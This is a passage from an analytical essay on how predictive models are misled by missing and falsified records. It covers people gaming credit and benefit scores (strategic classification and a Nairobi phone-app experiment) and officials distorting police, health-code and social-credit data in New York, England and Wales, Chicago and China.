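A model retrained after the honest families leave will rate immigrant claimants as twice as risky as others, while one retrained after the misreporters leave will rate them as about a fifth as risky. Either model would predict the remaining claimants accurately but be wrong about the families who might apply next year. The agency can't tell from its files which group left, because the number of families who withdrew doesn't indicate whether they were honest.

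Giving the remaining immigrant families extra weight wouldn't fix this. It could restore immigrant families' earlier share of the data, as the Current Population Survey does by weighting to fixed totals, but it would treat the families who left as if they were like the ones who stayed. Investigating a random sample of claimants, which helped in Rotterdam, would also miss the families who left, because they are no longer claimants.

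Models that ignore why records are missing will make a different kind of mistake. A crime model may treat a fall in 911 calls as a fall in crime, and a planner may treat a fall in Medi-Cal claims as a sign that fewer people need a clinic. A lender may treat an applicant with no bank account as a poor risk, though Brayne's results suggest that some such people avoid banks for reasons that have little to do with repaying loans.

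The records missing from a tool that locates people disproportionately belong to those trying hardest not to be found. ELITE's best addresses probably belong to people who renew their Medicaid on time and report their moves. A man who has paid cash for a room under a friend's name since 2022 may appear at an old address with a low score, or not at all. If officers follow the scores, they will mostly arrest people who kept their records up to date, and other immigrants who hear about the arrests will have a reason to stop updating theirs.

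## Falsification by the people recorded

Some people stay in the record but falsify what it shows about them, while immigrants who stop reporting their moves leave gaps in it. For example, a borrower may tidy up her phone before a lender reads it, and a family may leave its television off a benefit form.

### Hiding, staging and really changing

People who know that someone will score them can hide a trait, stage a trait or really change.

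| Response | Loan applicant | Benefit claimant |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding | Deletes texts from a lender chasing an old debt | Leaves the television off the form |
| Staging | Sends dozens of extra texts to look like a busy trader | Borrows a neighbour's child for the inspector's visit |
| Really changing | Pays off the old debt | Takes fewer shifts and earns less |

Hiding facts or staging behavior makes a model less reliable because it changes the record without changing the outcome the model predicts. A loan applicant who deletes texts about her debts is as likely to default as before, but her file now looks like that of someone without debts. If she instead pays off the debts, her file is cleaner and she is probably a safer borrower too. Similarly, a benefits claimant who actually cuts his hours may cost the government money, but a model that classes him as a low earner is correct.

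A staged record can be true. The applicant did send the extra texts, but it is wrong to infer from them that she does more trade. A score stays accurate if the outcome changes as much as past data would predict. Suppose that applicants with $100 more in savings used to default 2 percentage points less often. If someone saves $100 to raise her score and her risk falls by 2 points, the score is still accurate. If she borrows the $100 from her brother for a week, her risk hasn't changed, so her score is too high.

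Many real cases fall between genuine and staged behavior. In a 2018 survey in Kenya and Tanzania, qualifying for a bigger loan was one of the top five reasons people gave for saving in mobile-money accounts. Such savings are a real cushion against a bad month unless the person withdraws them once the loan arrives, in which case the saving was staged.

Benefit programmes supply clearer examples. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) describes an experiment in Indonesia that added a question about flat-screen televisions to a census. In a follow-up survey, households under-reported their televisions by 16 percent to look poorer. The experiment found no drop in television sales, so households were hiding sets they still owned or went on buying.

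In Colombia, local officials learned the formula that decided who qualified for social programmes. The manipulation that followed was worth about 7 percent of the national health and social security budget. That figure doesn't separate manipulation by families from manipulation by officials, but there were anecdotes of families moving or hiding their assets and even "borrowing and lending children".

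### A game between the scorer and the scored

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models hiding and staging as a three-step game between two players, called Jury and Contestant. Its example is a school that notices that children from homes with many books do better in class. If the school chooses pupils on this basis, parents can buy an attic full of books that nobody reads.

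1. Jury publishes a rule that accepts or rejects each person.
2. Contestant sees the rule and may change some features, at a cost that both players know.
3. Jury applies the rule to the changed features.

Acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and rejection is worth −1. A person facing rejection therefore gains 2 by getting in, and will change features whenever that costs less than 2. Jury's payoff is the probability of a correct decision,

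Pr[h(x) = f(Δ(x))]

Here x is the person's original features, Δ(x) is those features after the person changes them, f is the published rule, and h gives the correct decision for x.

Suppose a school wants to admit children whose homes had at least 100 books before it announced its admission rule. Families are spread evenly from 1 book to 200, and each new book costs 0.05. If the school admits everyone with 100 books or more, families with 61 to 99 will buy enough to reach 100, because even 39 books cost just 1.95. The rule then wrongly admits 39 of every 200 families, so its accuracy falls from 100 percent to 80.5 percent.

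The school can fix this by raising the threshold to 139 books. A family with 100 will buy 39 more and get in, but a family with 99 won't buy the 40 it would need, at a cost of 2. Every decision is correct again, though families who had between 100 and 138 books must now buy books they won't read to get in.

The repair works only because every family faces the same cost. Suppose a new book costs a rich family 0.025 and a poor family 0.1. With the bar at 139, a rich family that started with 60 books will get in and a poor family that started with 119 will not. Moving the bar doesn't help, because the rich family can always buy 60 more books than the poor one.

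Hardt and colleagues proved that an efficient algorithm can get as close as Jury likes to the best achievable accuracy if costs are "separable". Costs are separable when the cost of a change depends only on the value of the end point minus the value of the starting point, as it does with books. For costs in general, they showed that finding even a nearly best rule is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every large case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this hardness result to rules that are only better than similar rules. No algorithm can reliably find those in reasonable time unless two classes of computing problem, P and PLS, are the same. These hardness results concern the worst case, which a lender using a dozen features may never encounter.

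Hardt and colleagues also tried their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier even with only a little gaming and a very inaccurate estimate of the spammers' costs. But the spammers' reactions were simulated with a cost model, so the test couldn't show how real spammers would behave.

The game does not account for real change. Jury aims to classify families by their original features, so a family that buys 39 books and reads them all is treated the same as one that never opens them. The basic game also has no punishment, which matters for records that people must supply by law. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) examines how a scorer can use the risk of an audit to discourage falsification. Suppose the school has a 10 percent chance of spotting newly bought books, and the penalty for being caught is 10. The expected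 penalty is 1, so families will buy at most 19 books instead of 39.

### A credit score with one feature that is cheap to stage

A lender that expects staging should give less weight to whatever is cheap to stage, even if past data show that it predicts well. Suppose the right loan for an applicant, in dollars, is

100 + 20T + 10S

plus or minus some chance variation. T is how many texts the applicant sends and S is how long the applicant has held the same job. Both are in standard deviations from the average, and they are unrelated to each other. The lender has data from before anyone knew about the score, so an ordinary regression finds the weights 20 and 10.

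The lender now publishes the rule. Nobody can fake years in a job, but a third of applicants have cheap text bundles and can send extra texts. They send more if texts earn more, but each extra text is more trouble than the last, so they stop at some point. Suppose they add 0.15 standard deviations of texts for every dollar of weight. At a weight of $20 per standard deviation, they add 3 standard deviations, which raises their loans by $60. The lender can lower everyone's loan by the average increase, $20, to keep its total lending right. The applicants who sent extra texts then get $40 too much, and the honest two-thirds get $20 too little.

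If the weight on texts is *w*, the average squared error is

(20 − *w*)² + 0.005*w*⁴

The first term is the loss from neglecting real information in the texts, and the second is the damage from staging. Their sum is smallest where *w* + 0.01*w*³ = 20, which gives *w* = 10. The best rule puts half as much weight on texts as the past data support and does not change the weight on job length.

| Weight on texts | Typical error if nobody stages | Typical error once applicants respond |
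|---|---|---|
| $20, from past data | $0 | $28 |
| $0, leaving texts out | $20 | $20 |
| $6.70, after refitting once on the new data | $13 | $14 |
| $16.40, after refitting twice | $4 | $19 |
| $11.80, after refitting until the weight settles | $8 | $13 |
| $10, the best rule | $10 | $12 |

Lenders usually deal with gaming by keeping the rule secret and refitting it from time to time. In this example, the first refit cuts the weight on texts because staging has made them less informative. Applicants then have little reason to stage texts, so texts become informative again and the second refit raises the weight. The swings shrink in this example, but Björkegren and colleagues simulated a case in which the weights were still swinging after a thousand refits.

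Staged texts make the lender's score less accurate because some applicants can stage them more easily than others. If every applicant could stage texts equally well, they would all add the same number, and the lender could subtract that number from each applicant's total. The score would then be as accurate as before, although everyone would have wasted some effort.

### When staging helps the scorer

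Those differences can also be informative. Suppose the third of applicants with cheap text bundles are market traders with steady takings, and the right loan for them is $60 more than T and S indicate. Without staging, the lender can't tell who they are, and its typical error is $28. If it publishes a weight of $20, the traders stage enough to get an extra $60, the correct amount, and the error disappears.

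I chose the numbers so that the gain would match exactly, but a looser match would help too. Economists have long made this argument about education, which can show an employer that someone is able even if it teaches nothing useful, as long as able people find it easier. Some welfare programmes likewise make applicants queue or travel, on the theory that people with well-paid work won't bother. Queuing also deters ill people, so it selects for need only if the neediest can manage it.

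Staged activity makes a score even less reliable when the people who can most easily stage it are the ones the scorer wants to avoid. For example, applicants who have time to send texts all day may have it because they are out of work.

### Paying people to fool a phone app

Experiments can measure how much people stage their behavior and who does it best. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (*Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, 2025, the current version of their 2020 paper) report a trial with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Participants installed an app that logged how they used their phones, including calls, texts, battery level and which apps they opened. The app worked much like those lenders use to score borrowers, though financial regulations kept the researchers from making real loans.

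Each week the app offered a "challenge" with a cash payment. In some weeks participants got a flat sum whatever they did, so the researchers could record their normal behaviour. In others the app paid for one randomly chosen action, such as 3 Kenyan shillings (about 3 US cents) for each evening text, which let them measure how much people changed their behaviour for a given payment. Later challenges offered up to 1,000 shillings if the app "guessed" that the participant was, for example, a high earner. The researchers knew the true answers from an initial survey. Nobody could raise their income by making phone calls, so any change in phone use in response to these challenges was staged.

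The researchers used the single-action weeks to estimate how costly each behaviour was to change. In their model, the number of extra actions is the payment per action divided by that cost.

| Behaviour | Estimated cost | Extra actions a week for 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Text sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Text received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Text sent or received in the evening | 0.057 | 18 |
| Call made | 0.48 | 2 |
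| Call received | 1.11 | 0.9 |

The ranking makes sense, because texts are cheaper than calls. The figures are rough. A more direct estimate for texts sent was about 25 extra texts for each cent of payment, with a standard error of 16. Complicated measures, such as average call length, hardly changed. The most skilled tenth of participants found staging at least twice as easy as the least skilled tenth. People who called themselves tech-savvy found it only 9 percent easier, so most of the difference came from things the survey had not recorded.

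The researchers then built two kinds of rule. The ordinary rule used LASSO, a standard method that fits a linear formula and drops the weaker features. The adjusted rule also accounted for the staging costs. For income, the ordinary rule paid 0.63 cents per call made and 0.07 cents per text received, and deducted 0.40 cents per text sent. The adjusted rule cut the penalty on texts sent to 0.11 cents, dropped texts received, added a small penalty for evening texts and left calls almost unchanged. High earners sent fewer texts, so the smaller penalty gave people less reason to send fewer texts to look like high earners.

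Some participants saw only the target, while others also saw the formula. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) explain in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* that focus groups had struggled with decimals, so the app described the formula in whole shillings per ten texts or calls. Its sliders showed what different behaviour would earn. The table gives the typical gap, across all the targets, between what the rule paid people and what their true characteristics called for.

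| | Ordinary rule | Adjusted rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody paid to change | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| People paid, formula secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| People paid, formula disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the formula raised the ordinary rule's error by 23 percent, while switching to the adjusted rule and disclosing its formula raised error by only 9 percent. The difference between the disclosed rules is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02). For income alone, the adjusted rule also had a lower error ($3.48 against $3.68), but with about 80 weekly results per rule, that difference could easily be due to chance.

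Secrecy protected the ordinary rule mainly because people guessed wrong about what it rewarded. When participants didn't know the formula, 39 percent of the measured changes in their behaviour went in the direction that paid, compared with 75 percent when they did. People who didn't know the formula and were asked to act like a high earner tended to send more texts and make fewer calls, the opposite of what high earners did, though these changes were too noisy to be sure of.

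There are two reasons to discount these results somewhat. The phone data explained only about 3 percent of the variation in income, so staging made a poor rule worse, and the experiment doesn't show how much it would harm a good one. The cost model also overestimated the harm, predicting an error of $7.78 for the disclosed ordinary rule when the actual error was $4.64. Its prediction for the adjusted rule was much closer, at $4.02 against an actual $4.13.

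A lender can't easily replace the experiment with guesses about the costs. The researchers asked 171 people, including academics and staff at the research centre, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the payments, and the correlation between their predictions and the measured costs was only 0.30. Dropping features that look easy to manipulate isn't a good substitute either, because some of the most predictive features, such as average battery level, were among the easiest to manipulate.

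### Loans that require access to the phone

By 2018 an estimated 27 percent of Kenyan adults had an outstanding digital loan. Lenders' apps typically run in the background and collect data on calls, texts, movements and social media use. Borrowers who refuse access don't get the loan. Typical loans were small, about $4.80 in one study, so the experiment's weekly payments were a realistic incentive.

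What a borrower can falsify depends on where the lender gets its data. M-Shwari, a loan product sold through the phone company Safaricom, used Safaricom's own records of airtime and mobile-money use. Apps such as Branch and Tala read data from the borrower's phone. A borrower can delete a text from her phone but can't delete a call from Safaricom's records, though she can still make extra calls or use a rival's SIM card to keep some calls out of those records. In 2023 Google barred personal-loan apps in its store from reading borrowers' contacts and photos, two sources that borrowers could have edited.

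In the best-documented case of gaming, reported by Bloomberg in 2015, a scam artist spent months studying one lender's decisions, using 30 SIM cards to generate data, then stole $30,000 in a day and vanished. The lender had not published its rule, but the scammer worked it out from who got loans. Hardt and colleagues had warned about this weakness of secrecy.

Much less is known about ordinary borrowers. The evidence from the Kenyan and Tanzanian savers shows that many people know their behaviour affects their loans and act on it, but it does not show how much accuracy lenders lose as a result. The Nairobi participants are an imperfect guide to ordinary borrowers because they were volunteers who could skip a week and lose a few dollars at most. A borrower with rent due has a stronger motive to stage their behaviour, and has months to learn from friends what works. But a lender that refits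 its rule on actual repayments will discover some of the staging when loans fall due.

### Preference falsification

Unlike loan applicants, who try to stand out, people under political pressure usually try to blend in. In his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, the economist Timur Kuran called this preference falsification, which means publicly stating a view one doesn't hold because of expected punishment or reward.

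Falsified answers can erase the differences between people, while gaming a score can leave them intact. If 100 borrowers each send 30 extra texts to game a lender's score, the lender can subtract 30 from everyone's count. If 100 residents privately rate the mayor anywhere from 2 to 9 but all tell an official "9", no formula can recover their private ratings from the answers.

People's choices to falsify their views also depend on one another, because speaking out is safer when others do it. Kuran described this with thresholds, meaning the number of others who must already be protesting before a person joins. Suppose all 100 residents of a town privately oppose the government. One man will protest alone. Two people each need to see 2 others protesting, one needs 3, one needs 4, and so on up to a resident who needs 99. Nobody will join a single protester, so the man protests alone for years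 and the other 99 residents are recorded as content.

Then the police beat a bus driver. His sister, who had needed to see 2 protesters before joining, now needs to see only 1, so she joins. That makes 2 protesters, which is enough for the next person to join, and so on until all 100 are in the street. Only the sister's threshold changed, and nobody had to change their opinion of the government.

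Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, cites the fall of the Berlin Wall in East Germany and the Arab Spring in Tunisia as crises that surprised the rulers. Repression flattens public opinion, he writes, which hides how angry people are. Some authoritarian governments therefore run opinion polls that only officials may read, or set up petition systems.

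A model trained on the town's record, or on its residents' self-censored posts, could not distinguish the town from one where people really were content, even with more years of the same data. A lender discovers its mistakes one by one as loans fall due, but the government gets no such steady correction and may learn of its mistake only when the protests start.

The theory is hard to test for the same reason. If people in a quiet country revolt, an analyst can say that they had been hiding their views. If they don't revolt, the analyst can say that they were content or that their thresholds were never reached. People may not tell the truth after a regime falls either, because, as Kuran pointed out, those who had been happy with it have good reason to claim that they always hated it.

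## Falsification by the officials who collect

In the town where every resident rated the mayor a "9", the official at least wrote down what people told him. Other officials change or omit entries because their superiors judge them by the records they keep. A police commander whose district reports more robberies than last year may lose a promotion. A village official who reports nothing suspicious for a month may look idle to a superior who has asked for vigilance.

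The British economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem, now called Goodhart's law, in the 1970s. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) gives the usual version: a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Recorded crime is a useful measure as long as it rises and falls with actual crime. But a commander whose career depends on the figure can lower it either by preventing crimes or by recording fewer of them, and recording fewer is usually easier.

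*Police Manipulations of Crime Reporting* (Eterno, Verma and Silverman, 2014) quotes a similar warning from the psychologist Donald Campbell, who wrote in 1976 that relying heavily on an indicator will also "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". For example, an officer who talks a victim out of filing a complaint lowers the crime count and also leaves a crime uninvestigated.

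Falsifying data takes less effort for a collector, who only has to pick a different code from a menu, than for a loan applicant, who has to send extra texts to look busy. A commander can shift hundreds of entries in the same direction with one instruction.

### When serious assaults become minor ones

Suppose a police department ranks its districts on serious crime, and its rules class any assault that breaks a bone as serious. Two districts, East and West, each have 200 serious assaults and 400 minor ones a year. In half the serious cases, the victim can name the attacker. West's officers record all of those correctly, but they enter 60 of the other 100 as minor, reasoning that cases nobody will solve need not raise the district's serious-crime figures.

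| | East | West |
|---|---|---|
| Serious assaults that happened | 200 | 200 |
| Recorded as serious | 200 | 140 |
| Recorded as minor | 400 | 460 |
| All recorded assaults | 600 | 600 |

A hot-spot program trained on serious assaults would predict 30 percent fewer of them in West than in East. If the department split its patrols in proportion to those predictions, 59 percent would go to East. A program trained on all assaults would treat the districts alike, because West's officers reclassified assaults without changing the total.

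Suppose the department trains a model on West's files to read officers' descriptions and choose the category. Among assaults with a broken bone, the officers recorded every case with a named attacker as serious, but only 40 percent of the others. A model that always picks the more likely label will therefore class all the others as minor. It will record 100 serious assaults, compared with the officers' 140. It will match the files in 160 of the 200 cases but be right in only 100.

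Adding East's files would repair this model, since 70 percent of the cases without a named attacker would then be labeled "serious". The repair fails if the model also takes the district as an input, if more than five in six districts behave like West, or if officers change the description, for example from a broken wrist to a sore one. If officers never write a report, both the category and the total are wrong.

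### New York's retired officers

In 1994 the New York City Police Department (NYPD) introduced CompStat, a system that uses computer maps and regular meetings to hold commanders responsible for crime in their areas. It focuses on index crimes, serious offences such as robbery and burglary. Departments across the United States copied it, and the NYPD reported that index crime had fallen by almost 80 percent since 1990.

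In March 2012 John Eterno, a retired NYPD captain turned criminologist, and his colleagues emailed a questionnaire to 4,069 retired officers. Nearly half replied, and the researchers analysed 1,770 of the responses. The officers rated pressure from their superiors on a scale of 1 to 10.

| | Retired 1981–1993 | Retired 1994–2001 | Retired 2002–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew of reports changed to make the numbers look better | 30.3% | 34.5% | 55.5% |
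| Pressure to reduce index crime | 4.46 | 5.45 | 6.36 |
| Pressure to downgrade index crimes | 3.77 | 4.16 | 5.63 |
| Pressure to report accurately | 5.25 | 5.75 | 5.28 |

One of the retired officers had seen a robbery recorded as a theft and an assault, both lesser offences. Another said that officers recorded some thefts as "lost property" and adjusted the value of stolen goods to keep a theft below the serious category. Adrian Schoolcraft, a serving officer, secretly taped supervisors telling whole shifts not to take robbery reports from victims who would not come back to the station.

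CompStat seems to have made little difference at first. The share of officers who knew of altered reports was only 4 percentage points higher among those who retired in its first eight years than among those who retired before it, and officers in those years also felt more pressure to be accurate. The share rose much more in the last group to retire, which Eterno and colleagues attribute to the years when Michael Bloomberg was mayor.

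The survey can't date the change precisely. It asked everyone who had retired in 1994 or later about any time since 1994, so an officer who left in 2010 might have been remembering 1996. That officer also had 16 years under CompStat to come across an altered report, while nobody in the middle group had more than eight, and the longer exposure could explain part of the rise. The question also covered any instance an officer knew about, even secondhand, so the answers don't show what share of reports were altered.

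Hospital figures point the same way. Emergency visits for assault in New York rose from 25,181 in 1999 to 47,779 in 2006, while the police reported a substantial decline in assaults. But the hospital data were probably incomplete, since they include only 224 visits for gun assaults in 1999, when the city had more than 600 murders. Some of the increase may come from hospitals recording more of the cases they saw.

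The NYPD commissioned its own review by three former federal prosecutors. According to DNAinfo's *NYPD Audit Finds Thousands of Crimes Were Downgraded* (2013), the committee called the department's auditing "robust" and "professional" but recommended improvements. Eterno and colleagues point out that the committee studied the auditing system, not the crime reports themselves. The committee did find that "egregious" errors persisted in certain precincts even though supervisors had checked the reports.

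Eterno and Silverman still agree that serious crime in New York fell very substantially and question only the size of the fall, according to a review of their 2012 book, *The Crime Numbers Game*, in Criminal Law and Criminal Justice Books. Suppose the true fall was 70 percent, so that 30 crimes remained for every 100 in 1990. To report a fall of 80 percent, the police would have had to hide 10 of the 30. Hiding a third of all serious crime would greatly distort a model trained on recent records, but it would change the headline figure by only 10 percentage points.

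### England and Wales: crimes missing from the files

An inspection in England and Wales started from what people had told the police, so it could measure what the New York survey could not. According to The Week's *Police not recording one in five crimes, claims watchdog*, the UK Statistics Authority had already ruled in January 2014 that police-recorded crime no longer met the standard for official statistics, after James Patrick, a London police officer, claimed that forces massaged their numbers.

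*Crime Recording* (2014), a report by the police inspectorate HMIC, checked whether officers had recorded 6,880 crimes reported to all 43 forces. Officers had failed to record 19 percent, which implies over 800,000 unrecorded crimes a year. The share was 33 percent for violence and 26 percent for sexual offences. The inspectors also reviewed 3,246 decisions to cancel a recorded crime and judged 664 of them wrong, including more than 200 in rape cases.

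Of the crimes that were recorded, 96 percent were classified correctly. In West, the problem was almost the reverse, since every assault was recorded but many were mislabeled. The Chicago Office of Inspector General found that the city's police had misclassified 3.1 percent of a sample of assault-related incidents. But its auditors compared each code with the officer's description and did not check whether the description was true. That method can't detect crimes that nobody recorded or descriptions that an officer altered to fit the code.

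HMIC's inspectors looked for deliberate manipulation and found little hard evidence of it. Many officers alleged it in an online survey, but none came forward with proof. Several forces did admit that chasing targets had distorted their recording in the past. The inspectors mostly blamed weak supervision and officers who did not know the rules, so only part of the missing 19 percent counts as falsification. A model trained on the files would underestimate violence whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on the cause, because teaching officers the rules doesn't help those who are under pressure to break them.

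Recording has since improved a great deal. *How effectively do the police record crime?*, by the same inspectorate under its current name, HMICFRS, estimates that forces recorded 94.8 percent of reported crime in 2023–25, up from 80.5 percent in 2014. The rate for violent crime rose from 66.9 to 93.6 percent. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *The quality of police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales* gives a margin of error of 2 points for the 2014 estimate, so chance can't explain the change.

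Better recording causes a new problem for anyone who trains a model on the whole period. If victims reported exactly a million violent crimes in both years, the police would have recorded 669,000 in the first and 936,000 in the second, and the model would learn that violence had risen by 40 percent. Differences between forces have a similar effect. The best force recorded 98.1 percent of crimes and the worst 86.4 percent, so if people in both areas reported the same number, the best force would appear to have about 14 percent more crime.

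When officers closed a case as antisocial behaviour aimed at a particular person, they still recorded only 51.9 percent of the crimes involved, and half of those they left out were harassment. About 2.3 percent of recorded crimes should not have been recorded. HMICFRS says officers sometimes recorded a crime just in case, and attributes this to unfamiliarity with the rules. Another possible reason is Goodhart's law, since the inspectorate now grades forces on how well they record crime.

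Washington, D.C., has had no comparable inspection. The House Oversight Committee's *Leadership Breakdown* (2025), a report by the committee's Republican majority based on interviews with eight police commanders, accused the city's police chief of undermining the accuracy of crime data. Five days later, House Oversight Democrats' *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration's Attacks* (2025) replied that the evidence showed a significant fall in crime since 2023. Both could be right, because crime can fall while the data becomes less accurate, as Eterno and Silverman believe happened in New York.

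*The Metropolitan Police Department's Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* (2026), a report by the D.C. Office of the Inspector General, examined the department's safeguards, not the accuracy of individual records. Inspectors found that the police had closed their independent review unit around 2013 and never replaced it. In August 2025 a supervisor told a dispatcher to log calls about three separate burglaries under one number, thinking they concerned a single event. The police corrected the record only because the dispatcher had asked about it. Staff told the inspectors that such mix-ups were uncommon, but without a review unit the department had no systematic way of finding them.

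### From police files to predictions

In *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (2019), Richardson, Schultz and Crawford examined whether records from corrupt, biased or illegal policing reach prediction systems. They found 13 American jurisdictions that had developed or used predictive policing in years for which federal courts or government investigators had documented such policing. In nine, records from those years were available to the prediction system. The evidence for the other four was inconclusive.

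Richardson and colleagues had strong evidence only for Chicago that police records had gone into a system, rather than just being available to it. The police there had used some version of the Strategic Subject List since 2012. It scored people on their risk of being involved in a shooting, and most of its inputs came from arrest records. The US Justice Department reviewed police records from 2011 to 2016 and found a pattern of unconstitutional conduct, including officers' reports that video evidence contradicted. Some of those false reports led to false arrests.

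When Chicago released the list in 2017, it covered 398,684 people, and 56 percent of the city's Black men under 30 had a score. The study doesn't show how many of the arrests behind the scores were false, or how the scores would change without the false ones. False arrests can't be the only problem, since an analysis cited by Richardson and colleagues found that more than a third of the people listed had never been arrested or been a victim of crime, and that almost 70 percent of those people had a high-risk score.

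In the other two case studies, the link is an inference. The Justice Department had found that New Orleans police made unlawful stops and arrests and failed to investigate violence against women. Richardson and colleagues think it extremely likely that a prediction system used some of the resulting data, but too little about the system was public to check this. They had even less information about the systems in Maricopa County, Arizona, where the risk also extends to neighbouring police forces that share the county's data.

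Los Angeles is the closest match to the example of West. Its police recorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor ones between 2005 and 2012, which hid a 7 percent rise in violent crime. Nobody discovered the error until 2015, when the department was already working with PredPol. Richardson and colleagues found no evidence that PredPol's software used the misrecorded assaults.

Performance targets can lead officials to understate some figures and inflate others in the same records. NYPD commanders wanted few recorded serious crimes but many arrests and summonses, which made the police look active. Some officers therefore discouraged victims from reporting crimes, while others planted drugs on innocent people to meet quotas. A program trained on such records to predict crime hot spots would underestimate robberies, and a risk score for individuals would count those false arrests.

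The makers of PredPol and HunchLab said they relied on victims' reports, which keeps planted drugs from distorting a program's data. Officers can still mishandle those reports, though, and police in England and Wales failed to record one reported crime in five.

Richardson and colleagues doubt that anyone can reliably separate good police data from bad. That seems too pessimistic for unrecorded crime, because HMIC measured it by checking the original reports. An analyst who knows that a force recorded 67 percent of its violent crime can at least correct the total. The doubt is better founded for planted evidence, because the drugs in the evidence room match the false arrest report.

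### An app that scores the officials

Pressure to record too much is central to the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a policing system in Xinjiang that combines data on residents and flags people for investigation. Xinjiang is the region of western China where the government has detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. In 2019 the advocacy group Human Rights Watch published an analysis of the phone app that officials use to enter data into the platform. It had obtained a copy of the app and, with the German security company Cure53, reconstructed how the code worked.

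The app prompts officials to enter many details about each person, including their height, blood type and the colour of their car. It also prompts them to report behaviour that the authorities consider suspicious, such as avoiding the front door or not socialising with neighbours. When the platform flags someone, the app assigns an official to investigate and report back. It also scores officials on how well they complete their tasks, and supervisors can use it to monitor them.

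An official who has 40 households to enter by Friday can save time by copying last month's answers, especially for dull items like car colours. Questions about suspicious behaviour also expose him to blame. If he enters "nothing unusual" for a man who is later arrested, his name is on the entry, but if he reports a harmless man as suspicious, he will probably never hear about it. We would therefore expect careless answers to the dull questions and exaggerated answers to the questions about suspicious behaviour. But Human Rights Watch's evidence comes mainly from the app's code, which shows what the app required officials to enter, not how many of the answers were false.

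False entries may also do more harm in IJOP than in a trained model. Human Rights Watch found signs that much of the flagging relied on simple rules, such as investigating anyone who drives a car registered to someone else. Under this rule, one wrong entry about a car's owner sends police to someone's home, while the same entry would hardly change a model trained on a million records.

Outsiders have little chance of checking these entries. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares IJOP with five other AI systems from countries including the United States and Russia, and finds that centralised systems run by security or military institutions often escape formal oversight.

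### Grid workers and targets

Outside Xinjiang, much of the local information about Chinese residents comes from grid workers. Local governments divide their areas into grids, often of a few hundred households, and assign a worker to each. Grid workers visit homes and report hazards, disputes and newcomers, usually through a phone app, and their superiors often count the reports.

Suppose a worker has to file ten reports a week and finds only six things worth reporting. She can make up the difference by logging an overflowing bin, splitting one quarrel into two, or reporting a problem she has already solved. She may also leave out a serious dispute if it would count against her neighbourhood. A model trained on her reports would be trained on ten incidents a week, most of them trivial, whether the week was quiet or bad.

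China's leadership has complained about this kind of box-ticking. In December 2023 the central authorities issued guidance against "formalism at the fingertips", their phrase for apps that make local officials check in, upload photographs and collect points to prove that they are working. The guidance suggests the leadership considers the problem widespread, but it doesn't show how many entries are false.

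The evidence on deaths is better. In 2004 China's central government began setting ceilings on accidental deaths for each province, and exceeding them could harm officials' careers. The economists Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang reported in 2017 that far fewer death totals fell just above the ceilings than just below them. Safer roads and mines would lower deaths, but they would not produce such a sharp drop at the ceilings. Some of the reported fall in deaths may still have been real.

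The direction of the distortion depends on what superiors want. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that Chinese officials may suppress alerts when leaders demand stability and inflate them when leaders demand vigilance. A model trained on several years of such alerts would partly learn the leadership's changing priorities, and might treat a rise in alerts caused by a vigilance campaign as a rise in unrest.

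### The Henan health codes

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Chinese residents carried a health code on their phones, usually green, yellow or red. A red code could keep its holder off trains and out of public places. In 2022 several rural banks in Henan province froze their customers' deposits. Depositors from around the country planned to protest in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, and in June many of them found that their codes had turned red.

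Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the clearest case of officials manipulating the codes for political ends. The city's own disciplinary investigators later said that 1,317 depositors had received red codes without meeting the health criteria. Of these, 871 were outside Zhengzhou and had scanned a copy of one of the city's location codes that someone sent them. The city punished five officials.

Suppose a health agency had trained a model on that month's red codes to predict who was likely to be infected, and that another 3,000 codes were red for genuine reasons. About 30 percent of its "high-risk" examples would then have been healthy depositors at rural banks. If the training data had included financial records, the model would have learned to treat an account at a rural bank as a sign of COVID-19.

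The manipulation came to light because the victims were already in contact and could see what they had in common. If an official had turned a single critic's code red, it would have looked like an ordinary precaution. The 1,317 cases are therefore weak evidence of how often officials misused the codes.

### Social credit records

In China, "social credit" mostly means blacklists, regulatory records on companies and various local schemes. The government has no single national score for its citizens, although foreign reports have often described one. The best-known blacklist belongs to the Supreme People's Court and names people who have failed to obey a court judgment, typically by not paying a debt. Those on it can't buy plane tickets or seats on high-speed trains. Regulators keep other lists, for instance of companies that break food safety rules.

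The quality of these records depends on who enters them. The court's list starts from a judgment, so the debt is usually well documented. But a clerk may enter the wrong person, and a judge has to decide whether a debtor is refusing to pay or has no money. The list also leaves out everyone whose creditors never sued. It is therefore a reasonably good label for "doesn't pay debts" for the people it names, but a poor one for everyone else.

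Points schemes depend much more on local reporting. In Rongcheng, a city in Shandong province, residents started with 1,000 points, gained more for good deeds such as volunteering, and lost some for misconduct. Someone has to report these acts, and a village official may record his cousin's good deeds and forget a stranger's. If the city compares villages, he also has a reason to inflate everyone's points. A model that used the points as a measure of trustworthiness would partly learn whom the official favors. Combining schemes from several cities would make the measure even less reliable, because the same act can earn different points in each.

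### Replacing the official with a sensor

Supporters of automated systems can reply that sensors and central databases remove the official's discretion. An electricity meter records usage and a camera logs cars regardless of whether an official wants a promotion or has a quota to fill. Central storage also helps. If patrol officers can't edit the call log, an inspector can use it to find the reports they ignored.

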